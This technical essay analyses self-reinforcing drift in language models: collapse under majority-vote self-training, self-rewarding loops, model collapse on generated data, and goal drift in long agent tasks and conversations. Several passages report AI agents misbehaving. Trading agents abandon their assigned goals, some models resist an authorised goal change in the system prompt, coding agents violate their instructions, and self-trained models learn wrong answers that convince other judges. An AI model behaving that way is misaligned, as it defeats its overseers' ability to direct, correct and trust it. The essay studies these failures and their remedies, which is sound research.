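If half the problems lean each way, their pushes on v cancel. Whether that balance lasts depends on the slope of F. Suppose the logits are 0.5 and −0.5, and a chance fluctuation raises them all by 0.1. The problems at 0.6 then push up with a force of 0.067, while those at −0.4 push down with a force of only 0.047, so the shared shift grows. If the logits start at 2 and −2, the same fluctuation gives forces of 0.076 up and 0.084 down, and the shift shrinks. F peaks at |z| = ln(2+√3), or about 1.317, so a shared shift grows when the probabilities are between about 0.21 and 0.79 and shrinks when they are outside that range.

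Two processes then compete. Each problem gradually becomes confident and leaves the unstable range, which takes a time proportional to N. Meanwhile the shared shift grows at a speed that does not depend on N. Adding problems gives the shift more time, and beyond a critical number it overturns the minority before they have settled:

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² ln[0.096/F(z₀)]).

Here z₀ is the initial size of the logits and 0.096 is the peak value of F. The constant 2.6 comes from simulations and varies slowly with noise. For λ = 0.1 and z₀ = 0.5, the formula gives about 510 problems.

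In Ding's simulations with these values, the transition came at 536 problems. The model began with the right answer leading on 80% of the problems. Well below the threshold, its accuracy stayed near 80%. Well above it, every problem ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%. Near the threshold, runs with identical settings collapsed in some cases and not in others, and random noise decided the outcome within the first 100 or so passes. When every problem started outside the unstable range, the model changed none of its answers, even with far more problems and ten times as much training. But a mostly confident population, with 30% of the problems undecided, still collapsed at about 14,700 problems.

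This accounts for the pattern in language models, where small sets were stable and large ones were not. It doesn't yet predict where the boundary lies, because Ding did not test a pretrained language model and nobody has measured λ for the one that He and colleagues used. It also fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that the errors in a batch can look almost independent early on, since a small shared component can still be growing at that point.

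### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding then tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models. Given six digits, it had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained it on correct answers until its accuracy was between 82% and 92%, then switched to majority voting.

One version of the network had no shared direction. It scored each input twice, the second time with the input's two halves swapped, and took the difference, which cancelled anything that raised every score equally. This version never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added a shared term back to it, at least as strong as a problem's effect on its own answer, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse. The ordinary network, which has a strong shared direction, collapsed more often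 with more problems and with less confident starting answers.

Predicting individual outcomes was less successful. Ding measured the strength of the sharing and the starting logits in each network before the voting began, then ran the simple model with those values. Its predictions were correct for 71% of 154 combinations of network and dataset size, while always predicting collapse would have been correct for 73%. The model was better at ranking runs by risk. About 87% of the time, it assigned a higher risk to a run that collapsed than to one that did not. Nearly all its errors were collapses it failed to predict. In one set of 42 runs, it predicted essentially no growth of the shared shift, but 17 collapsed.

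Part of the reason is that the sharing changes as the network learns. A network also has a protective form of coupling, in which becoming surer of one answer makes it surer of its existing answers to other problems. In one case the strength of this coupling, measured as a fraction of a problem's effect on itself, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data. The value of *a* in the linear equation had therefore changed during training, so a safety margin measured at the start was already out of date.

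Ye and colleagues found a way to weaken the self-reinforcement in a real language model. Their method still rewards agreement, but it leaves the tokens of the final answer out of the update, so the model can raise its reward only by changing the reasoning that leads to the answer. Training stayed stable for ten passes, and the small Qwen model reached 67.3% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 68.3% for training on correct answers. Training was also stable when they restored a quarter of the update on the answer tokens, but accuracy slowly declined when they restored half, and the model quickly collapsed when they restored three quarters. The largest model in their main experiments had 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on much larger ones.

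### A pull towards even odds

Another option is to leave the self-reinforcement in place and add a restoring term. The following worked example is not from Ding's paper. It takes a single problem with two answers, three samples per vote and a learning rate of 1, and puts a pull towards even odds beside the push from the vote:

dz/dt = F(z) − kz.

Since a is about 1/8 near even odds, a small lead grows at the rate 1/8 − k, so even odds are stable only if k exceeds 1/8. If k is smaller, the lead grows until the two forces balance, at F(z) = kz. F(z)/z falls steadily as z moves away from zero, so there is one such point on each side of zero, and both are stable. At k = 0.05, the balance is at z = 1.77, and whichever answer began slightly ahead ends with a probability of about 0.85.

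| Strength of the pull, k | Final probability of the leading answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.125 or more | 0.50 |

Even a weak pull toward the anchor limits the deviation here, unlike in the linear equation, because the push from the vote fades as the model nears certainty. But that limit can be far from the anchor.

Larger votes need a stronger pull. The same calculation gives a threshold of 3/16 for five samples and about 0.27 for nine. This is consistent with experiments by He and colleagues, in which runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass through the data.

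A pull strong enough to make even odds stable also stops the model from learning anything, since it then gives each answer half the time. A designer might instead pull the model towards its starting point. Suppose it starts with a 0.60 probability of giving the leading answer. With a pull of strength k = 0.15, that probability settles at 0.73, because the vote already favours the leading answer when training begins. At k = 1, it settles at 0.61. The stronger pull prevents most of the damage if the leading answer is wrong, but also most of the improvement if it is right.

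### A bonus for balanced answers

Ding proposes a restoring term that avoids this trade-off by acting only on the shared direction. The training program averages the probability of one answer over all the problems in a batch and adds a bonus, with weight γ, for the entropy of that average. Entropy measures uncertainty and is greatest when the average is one half, so the bonus pushes the average back if a shared shift tilts it. The bonus exerts no force when the problems are evenly split, and the model can still become confident in its answer to each one.

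The threshold follows from the same comparison of push and pull. At even odds, the slope of F adds 1/8 to the growth of the shared shift and the bonus subtracts γ/4, so the shift dies out if γ exceeds 1/2. A smaller weight is enough when the odds are less even. In simulations of the simple model with up to 8,192 problems, no run collapsed at γ = 0.5 or above, and accuracy stayed about where sharpening alone would have left it. At γ = 0.25, the model did not collapse with 512 problems but did with 8,192. The bonus relies on the true answers being roughly balanced, so it would introduce errors if most of them were the same.

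In the Transformer, the bonus worked as intended. Without it, seven of eight runs ended up giving nearly the same answer to every input, while none of the 24 runs with γ at 0.5 or more did. Accuracy still fell from 82% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The network had become confident in a balanced set of answers that had little to do with the task and matched no simple feature of the input more than 58% of the time.

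Ding's measurements of the network before the voting began suggest why. On a scale where an update on one problem moves that problem's own answer by 94, updates had a strength of about 14,500 along the direction that moves all answers together. They had strengths of 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300 along three other directions, which raise some answers and lower others. Self-reinforcement could drive the network along any of these directions. The bonus measured only the overall balance of the answers, so it held that balance while the network drifted in a direction that didn't change the balance.

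Ding concludes that a complete remedy would have to damp every collective direction not aligned with the network's current predictions. That would make those predictions the anchor, so the remedy would also preserve the wrong ones, which were 18% of this network's predictions at the start.

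## Models trained on their own grades and outputs

A restoring term can correct a model's wrong answers only if it brings in information from outside the model. That information can enter through the grades or the text the model trains on, but developers have tried letting the model produce most of each.

### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, replaced human graders with the model they were training. They first trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model, on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. They kept a grading example only if its scores ranked the answers as people had.

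In each round, a separate, fixed model writes new prompts. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt and grades each answer out of five, three times, using written criteria such as relevance and clarity. The program averages the grades, pairs the best answer with the worst, and applies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a stored reference model as the baseline. The retrained model then writes and grades the answers for the next round.

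After two rounds, the model won 20.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, up from 9.9%, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Its grading also improved, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of answer pairs, up from 78.7%. But training on the grading examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, so the human rankings contributed far more to it than the loop did. The researchers also relied on outside judgement during the rounds, using another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training.

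Meanwhile, the average answer more than doubled in length, and evaluators tend to rate longer answers higher. A constant preference for length would act like the bias b in the linear equation. If training on longer answers also strengthened the preference, that effect would add to the self-reinforcement a. Two rounds are too few to distinguish a constant preference from a growing one.

### Agreement with the previous round

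In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran the loop for longer on a smaller model, Llama-3. Small models are poor at grading answers in words, so the program scored each answer by how much more probable it was under the current model than under the starting model. The table gives the average accuracy on five sets of test questions for this plain loop and for their modified version, also called CREAM.

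| Rounds of self-reward | Plain loop | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Wang and his co-workers blame the decline on forced choices. Two answers may be equally good, but the program must still label one as better, and training makes the model surer of that arbitrary label. CREAM therefore ranks five answers twice, once with the current model and once with the model from the previous round. If the rankings agree on eight of the ten possible pairs, the consistency C is 0.8. The program averages C over all prompts, then trains on the chosen order with weight C and on the reverse order with weight 1−C. If P is the probability that the model gives to the chosen order, the loss is

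−C ln P − (1−C) ln(1−P),

which is lowest at P = C. With C = 0.8, the push stops at a logit of 1.39. In the plain loop, C is effectively 1 and the push never stops.

CREAM's restoring term pulls the model towards indifference between the two answers. Each model is compared with the one before it, so the reference moves, and the pull weakens as successive models agree more. Their average consistency rose from 0.73 after the first round of self-reward to 0.92 after the second. If two successive models both overrate long answers, they will agree about them, and CREAM will reinforce that preference at nearly full weight.

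The researchers also tried an external reward model in place of the previous round's model. Llama-2, a weaker model whose own judgement was poor, began at 49.4%. After one round, it averaged 50.2% with the external reward model and 48.8% without it. The change made almost no difference for Llama-3.

### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved a guarantee for a simplified loop. The reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. After T rounds with n training examples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its top answer a probability of 1−δ or less is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

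(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1+√(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here κ₀ measures the starting model's uncertainty as the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the top answer. The constant c is the lowest probability of any top answer in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the next most likely answer. Fu and colleagues assume that c and γ stay above zero, that the family of models contains the ideal update, and that β, the weight of the KL penalty, is at most about 1/√n. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a model that starts with high uncertainty can still end up confident.

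The "top answer" is the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the earlier two-answer problem, the wrong answer starts at probability 0.60. Under this reward, an exact update multiplies the logit by 1+1/β, so a is 1/β per round. With β = 0.1, which is small enough for n = 100, the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.99 in one round. The confidence (c = 0.60) and the gap (γ = 0.41) stay well above zero, and the outcome counts as a success under the theorem.

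Fu and colleagues' result protects against low initial confidence, but a wrong preference survives and grows, even though they describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. Their theorem also does not apply to a judge that grades in words and systematically overrates some kind of answer, because such grades are not the model's log-probabilities.

### Wrong answers that convince other judges

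*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) measured the effect of training with a biased judge. Qwen3 models answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Two rounds of DPO then trained the models to favour accepted answers over rejected ones. Zhou made the models reply in a format that suppressed their reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers to exploit. Zhou checked the results against an answer key that neither the judge nor the training program saw.

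On 1,319 test problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's acceptance of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a control run, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the correct answer and changed nothing else. Acceptance stayed level and accuracy rose by about three points, so the judge's reward had caused the inflated acceptance.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so more accurate models have less room to drift. When the models could reason at length, accuracy began at 84% and the gap after training was only about 9 points.

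Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had not been used in the training. The table shows each judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepted.

| Judge | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 0.44 | 0.55 |

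The wrong answers had become more convincing to judges from other companies too. Training against the three-judge panel raised the panel's false-positive rate from 0.41 to 0.73, and a fourth judge outside the panel accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and the training selected for mistakes they shared.

Telling the judge to recompute the answer and to reject the proposed one when unsure left the false-positive rate at 0.719. The rate fell to 0.012 when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, even with the proposed answer in view, and was about the same when it had to solve the problem without seeing the proposed answer. Zhou also based the training reward on this blind solution, and the judge then accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy hardly changed, so the new reward prevented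 the drift without teaching the model much.

A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. In this experiment, that error rate was only 7%, because the judge could solve problems that the answering format had made hard. The advantage shrinks when judge and model are equally weak. On programming tasks, having the judge commit to its own answer first narrowed the gap between acceptance and success rates from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it slightly for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare exactly, which an essay does not have. If the judge is a copy of the model with the same weaknesses, its independent answer is equivalent to one more of the model's answers in a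 majority vote.

### Rare things disappear

Models can also drift because of the text they are trained on, even when no grades are involved. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *model collapse* for the loss of information over successive models, each trained on text from the one before. Rare material disappears first, and later the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original text.

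Suppose a kind of sentence makes up 0.1% of the original text, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences from its predecessor. The chance that a sample contains none of these sentences is 0.999^1000, about 37%. If that happens, and models only reproduce the proportions they see, no later model will write one. The expected share of these sentences stays the same from one generation to the next, so a is zero, and the share follows a random walk that stops if it reaches zero.

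Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for a bell curve refitted in each generation to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation's curve. The curve's expected distance from the original data grows without limit, and its variance shrinks to zero, though more slowly with larger samples. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically falls by about 1% each time, to less than 1% of its original value after 500 generations.

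They then retrained OPT-125m, a small language model, on successive generations of text that began with Wikipedia articles. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Models that trained only on generated text became worse at predicting real articles. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Those runs also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original data.

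### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep their old data, as they usually do. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Test error rose at every model size they tried when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. Dataset size did not fully explain the difference, because replacing the data with ever larger amounts of purely generated text still made the models worse, though more slowly.

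Their proof concerns linear regression. Let E be the test error of a model trained on real data alone. After n generations, the error is

nE if new data replace old, and E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulate.

Generation i supplies only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds 1/i² times the first generation's squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, replacing the data each time multiplies the squared error by 100, while accumulating it multiplies the error by only 1.63, even though real data make up just 1% of the accumulated data.

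In this proof, each generation adds new noise but does not amplify old errors, so a is again zero. If each model instead exaggerates the deviation in its training data by a factor of 1+a, adding its output to n equal batches multiplies the average deviation of the data by 1 + a/(n+1). For a = 0.1, the deviation grows by a factor of only 1.8 between the second generation and the thousandth. If each model's output replaced the earlier data, the deviation would double about every seven generations. Accumulating data slows self-reinforcement enormously, but the deviation still grows without limit.

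Two results fit this calculation. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulated pictures of faces, error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a later proof that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, kept the mixture constant instead. If each round uses λ generated examples for every real one, they prove that retraining is stable near the best available model when

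λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between that best model and the real data, α measures how sharply the fit worsens as a model moves away from the best one, and L measures how much that sharpness can vary between examples. Even if the best model is perfect (ε = 0), the condition requires more than two-thirds of the data to be real. The condition is enough for stability but may be stricter than necessary. In the paper's experiments with faces, training on a half-and-half mixture gave images about as good as training on real data alone. The result also holds only near the best model, and a poor first model may start outside that region.

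### How much outside data is enough

A simpler calculation shows where a threshold comes from. Suppose each round of training multiplies a deviation by 1+a. If a share m of the next training set comes from the anchor and has no deviation, mixing it in scales the deviation by 1−m. The deviation shrinks when

(1+a)(1−m) < 1, or m > a/(1+a).

At a = 0.1, the threshold is about 9%. The restoring strength k in the linear equation is m(1+a). The table includes a steady bias of 0.01 per round.

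| Anchored share m | Multiplier per round | Final offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | none reached |
| 5% | 1.045 | none reached |
| 10% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.02 |

If the share of anchor data is just above the threshold, the deviation is stable in principle, but it settles at a hundred times the bias from one round. Stronger self-reinforcement also raises the threshold quickly. If a is 1, so that each round doubles the deviation, more than half the data must come from the anchor.

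The calculation follows a single deviation and assumes that a stays constant. It leaves out sampling noise, so it cannot show whether the anchored share is large enough to contain the rare sentences. It also assumes that the anchored data are correct and cover the direction the model is drifting in. A million human-written recipes, for example, would do little to correct drift in a model's medical advice.

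Recent experiments suggest that 10% fresh data per round can be too little. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the kind of model used to generate images, which produces samples by removing noise step by step. With 10% fresh data, the distribution spread out as errors accumulated, while with 90% it stayed stable. If the simple threshold applied, the spreading would imply that a was above 0.11, but a large steady bias could look the same over a few rounds. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that one such bias, the error from cutting the diffusion process short, is enough to move the model progressively away from the data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from a geometric analysis that more human data is needed than earlier work implied.

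Developers may not know m either. Both diffusion studies assume that samples aren't marked as real or generated, and according to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of collapse give no procedure for telling whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. If a developer counts 12% of a dataset as human writing but a quarter of that came from a model, the true share is 9%, just below the threshold for a = 0.1. Text from a different model may not serve as an anchor, because when models train on one another's output, a model's errors can return to it through the other models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines this setting.

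### When people choose what to keep

People often select generated material before it enters a training set, by sharing the pictures they like or discarding poor answers. *Self-consuming generative models with curated data provably optimize human preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) proves that training a model on its own outputs, selected in this way, optimizes it for human preferences. This selection brings in outside judgement, but it pulls the model towards what people choose, which may differ from the original data.

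A small preference can have a large effect over repeated rounds of training. Suppose a model produces serious and cheerful pictures equally often. People see two random pictures at a time and keep one, and the model is retrained on the pictures they keep. When a pair contains one of each kind, they keep the cheerful one 60% of the time. If p is the cheerful share, it becomes p + 0.2p(1−p) after each round, and it passes 95% after 14 rounds. The model has improved if the anchor is the selectors' average preference, but it has drifted if the anchor is the original collection, because it has lost nearly half of that content.

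*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites work that found biased selection can also speed up the collapse it is meant to prevent. A self-rewarding model is an extreme case because the selector changes along with the material it selects.

### What an internal record cannot settle

A hidden answer key revealed the drift in Zhou's experiment. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proved that a developer without such a key cannot detect drift by studying the system's logs, however closely, if a drifted run and an undrifted run could both produce the same logs. Whether two such runs are possible depends on the system and its surroundings, so someone has to establish it for each deployment.

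They give the example of a coding agent that has to update one service, which it reaches through an alias. The alias leads to the right service in one environment and the wrong service in another, but the agent's program, its inputs and every response it receives are the same in both. No analysis of the logs can therefore determine which service the agent changed, but an authenticated identity for the service can.

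Arithmetic problems are different because the problem itself determines the answer. The record in Zhou's experiment contained enough information to identify the wrong answers, and the judge found most of them once it had to solve the problems itself. By contrast, if a model has learned to write longer answers, its record may not show whether its users wanted them. Similarly, if a generated collection lacks a certain kind of sentence, only the original data can show whether the real text it descends from ever contained one.

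Extra information is enough for a correct verdict if and only if all possible runs that match in both the record and the extra information also match in whether they drifted. When this condition isn't met, Li and colleagues still allow for statistical monitoring. If one in 200 runs with a certain record has drifted, a monitor that reports "no drift" for that record will be right 99.5% of the time, but always wrong about the runs that drifted. Learning the drift rate requires checking a sample of such runs against a source outside the record.

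## Drift over long tasks and conversations

A language model with fixed weights can still drift by continuing patterns in its own earlier actions. Documents usually continue the patterns of their earlier pages, so a model trained on them learns to predict what comes next from its earlier actions as well as from the instructions at the top.

A simplified calculation shows how this creates a loop that sustains both on-goal and off-goal behavior. Suppose the instructions alone put the logit of an on-goal action at 3, a probability of 95%. Each on-goal action in the record adds 0.5 to the logit, and each off-goal action subtracts 0.5. After four on-goal actions, the probability that the next one is on-goal is 99%. If the record instead contains ten off-goal actions, the logit is −2 and the probability is 12%, with the same weights and instructions.

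The measured effect is often weaker. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether some code was ready for use, after conversations in which 90% of the earlier answers were the same. The history moved the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by more when the model was already uncertain. Five earlier turns had the same effect as fifty. If the model's own answers became the history, an effect of this size would fade rather than compound, because even a 90% majority moved the next answer only slightly.

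*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors as the share of errors in their history rose, and that this happened in larger models too. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong.

### Trading agents under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as managers of a simulated investment fund. The instructions told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and stocks that served one goal worked against the other. For 30 simulated quarters, news reports and emails argued for the opposite goal but never ordered the agent to switch. The drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in goal-aligned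 stocks fell below the share in a run without this pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding that this was the agent's only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for between 2 and 64 quarters before returning to its emissions goal. Longer profit phases produced more drift, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs. But after the longest profit phase, with pressure added, it failed to sell many of the stocks it already held, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of inaction.

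To find the cause, the researchers replaced the detour with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions explains little. When they replaced the agent's replies during the detour with random strings, drift tended to rise with the number of replies, though most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. When they emptied the context after the detour but left the portfolio as it was, the upward trend disappeared. This is the clearest evidence that drift is driven by the record of earlier actions, which opposes the instructions after a detour. An agent that starts on-goal builds up a record that supports the instructions, which also explains why pressure alone did so little when the instructions were strong.

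*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading test in March 2026 with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Each model then continued for ten quarters from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. When the record included a 32-quarter detour, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned. Many of the other models invested new money in the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

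In another test, the experimenters waited 15 quarters and then changed the goal in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A strong pull towards past behaviour can therefore block an authorised change as well as an unwanted one.

Drift also depends on the direction of the pressure. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than instructions that supported either, and violations tended to become more frequent over time. This preference for security and privacy acts like the steady bias b in the linear equation, and the record of earlier violations adds to a.

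### A claimed restoring force

These experiments suggest that a record can amplify drift, but they do not establish that drift grows without limit. Dongre and colleagues argue that in conversations it settles. They measured D, the KL divergence between a model and GPT-4.1 when both continue the same conversation, and described its course as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

Here g is the systematic change at a given level of divergence, η is noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is negative whenever D is large, the conversation has a restoring force. To look for one, they fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

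D(t+1) − D(t) = c + sD(t) + noise.

A negative slope s means high divergence tends to fall. The line crosses zero at −c/s, the estimated equilibrium. In the linear model, s corresponds to a−k.

The study used two tasks. In one, a model rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, while successive requests pushed it towards a chatty tone and personal anecdotes. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in online shopping and airline booking. The study tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, with and without two reminders of the goal. The fitted lines cover the Llama models and GPT-4.1.

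| Model | Slope without reminders | Slope with reminders | Equilibrium without reminders | Equilibrium with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | −1.25 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | −1.01 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | −2.44 | 20.4 | 17.6 |

Every slope is negative, and Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift is bounded and that reminders lower the level at which it settles. However, the estimated level rose for the 70-billion-parameter model. The customer simulations support reminders more consistently. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12% in the three models tested, and their scores for keeping to their goals, as rated by another model, rose by 16% to 27%.

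### What noise alone would produce

Regressing the change in divergence between turns on the current reading can also give a negative slope when nothing pulls the model back. Suppose divergence never drifts and each reading is a constant plus independent noise with variance σ², D(t) = μ + e(t). The change between turns is then e(t+1) − e(t). An unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one because the next draw is independent of it. The covariance of the change with the current reading is −σ² and the variance of the reading is σ², so the slope is −1. The regression explains half the variance in the changes, because half of that variance comes from e(t).

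The slope is even lower in short series, averaging −(1 + 1/n) with n changes. One eight-turn run has seven changes, which gives an expected slope of −1.14. The rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report are consistent with fits to seven changes, and the three slopes without reminders average −1.15. For GPT-4.1 and the larger Llama model, the line explains 49% of the variance, almost exactly the share expected from independent noise.

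A random walk has no restoring force, and its fitted slope approaches zero over a long series. Over eight turns, however, the slope averages about −0.53 because the regression compares each reading with the average of the same short path. A slope reliably below zero therefore does not rule out a random walk.

Using GPT-4.1 as the reference also makes the divergence hard to interpret. A Llama model words things differently from GPT-4.1 on the first turn, before any drift can occur, so much of a divergence of 15 or 20 nats may be an ordinary difference between models. GPT-4.1 compared with itself should have little drift to correct, yet its slope is −0.96, close to that of the larger Llama model.

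In these data, divergence did not grow rapidly over eight to ten turns. Slower growth could easily have been missed, because a deviation that grows by 1% a turn is only about 8% larger after eight turns.

### Displacement and recovery

Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues nearly the opposite, that drift can slow but cannot reverse as long as the conversation continues and nobody clears the context. When a user corrects a reply, the uncorrected version stays in the context and can still influence later replies, and users rarely correct everything. Yao offers no measurements, and the conclusion is stronger than the premises support, because newer text can outweigh an old error that remains in the context.

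An experimenter could separate these possibilities by copying a conversation at one point, pushing half the copies off the goal, then continuing all of them under the same conditions without further pushing. Because all the copies use the same model, the gap between the two groups doesn't include the constant difference from GPT-4.1. If the restoring force exceeds self-reinforcement by 0.2 per turn, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.33 after five turns and 0.11 after ten. In a random walk, the gap stays at 1 on average, and on Yao's account it stays the same or grows. If the readings are only independent noise around a constant, the gap vanishes by the next turn.

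Testing for a restoring force requires many copies of the same conversation, because copies diverge even when undisturbed. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and found that about 35% of pairs of runs with identical starts ended in different groups of similar texts. Kaplanski then injected passages meant to redirect the loop. When the program kept only the last 12,000 characters, a 400-token passage pushed 36% of runs out of their starting group and left them outside it at the end. When it kept the full history, about half the runs stayed out after a 400-token passage, and 75% to 80% did after a 1,500-token passage. An apparent restoring force can therefore be the injected passage dropping out of the context. The same truncation would remove the original instructions unless the program keeps them separately.

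*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) reports a displacement test on factual questions, in which a user insisted more and more strongly on a wrong answer and then withdrew the pressure. Seven open models each answered 500 questions from two question sets. After the user asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure, the probability of the wrong answer was still 0.30 higher on average than in a fresh conversation. Requests to start afresh, retractions and self-checks restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Removing the pressured part of the conversation restored it in all 14.

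In the five combinations with the largest excess, Shnaidman removed the pressure a little at a time:

| Pressure left in the context | Excess probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.46 |
| All but the strongest turn | 0.41 |
| Only the weaker turns | 0.28 |
| None | 0.00 |

This supports Yao's point that old content keeps its influence, but other results contradict the claim that drift cannot reverse. In one combination, pressure raised the wrong answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.93, and a simple request brought it back to 0.11 with the whole history still in place. Across all 14 combinations, adding trusted evidence drawn from the answer key cut how often models chose the wrong answer from 41% to 4%, again without deleting anything. That evidence came from outside the conversation, and an effective anchor must also bring in outside information.

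Shnaidman scored a single answer after each attempted repair, so the experiment does not show how fast a model returns over many turns. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) followed agents for longer after disturbing their work on scientific problems. Of the effects that spread beyond the first affected turn, 17% later disappeared without help and 83% lasted to the end. GPT-5.1's return to its goal in the trading test is the strongest sign of a restoring force among these results, since the instructions stayed in the context and the inherited record conflicted with them.

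### Longer and real conversations

Recent measurements differ on how drift develops. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of coding agents and asked copies of the model short personal questions at different points, such as which programming language it preferred. In a fresh chat, models tended to reply that they had no preferences, but after a stretch of real work many named a favourite. The change had appeared by the first measurement, a tenth of the way through a session, and did not grow afterwards. Its size is uncertain because five judging models disagreed even about its average direction. A change in how models answer also need not mean that their objectives have changed.

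Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that, in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to their usual character when discussing code but moved away from it when discussing therapy or philosophy, so neither a nor k is a fixed property of a model.

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions with a care assistant for older adults. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of replies that drifted rose from 3% at the start to a peak of 38% about two-thirds of the way through. Episodes of drift lasted just over two replies on average. Some sessions contained more than one episode, so the assistant sometimes returned to its task with the conversation history still in its context, though the users may have brought it back.

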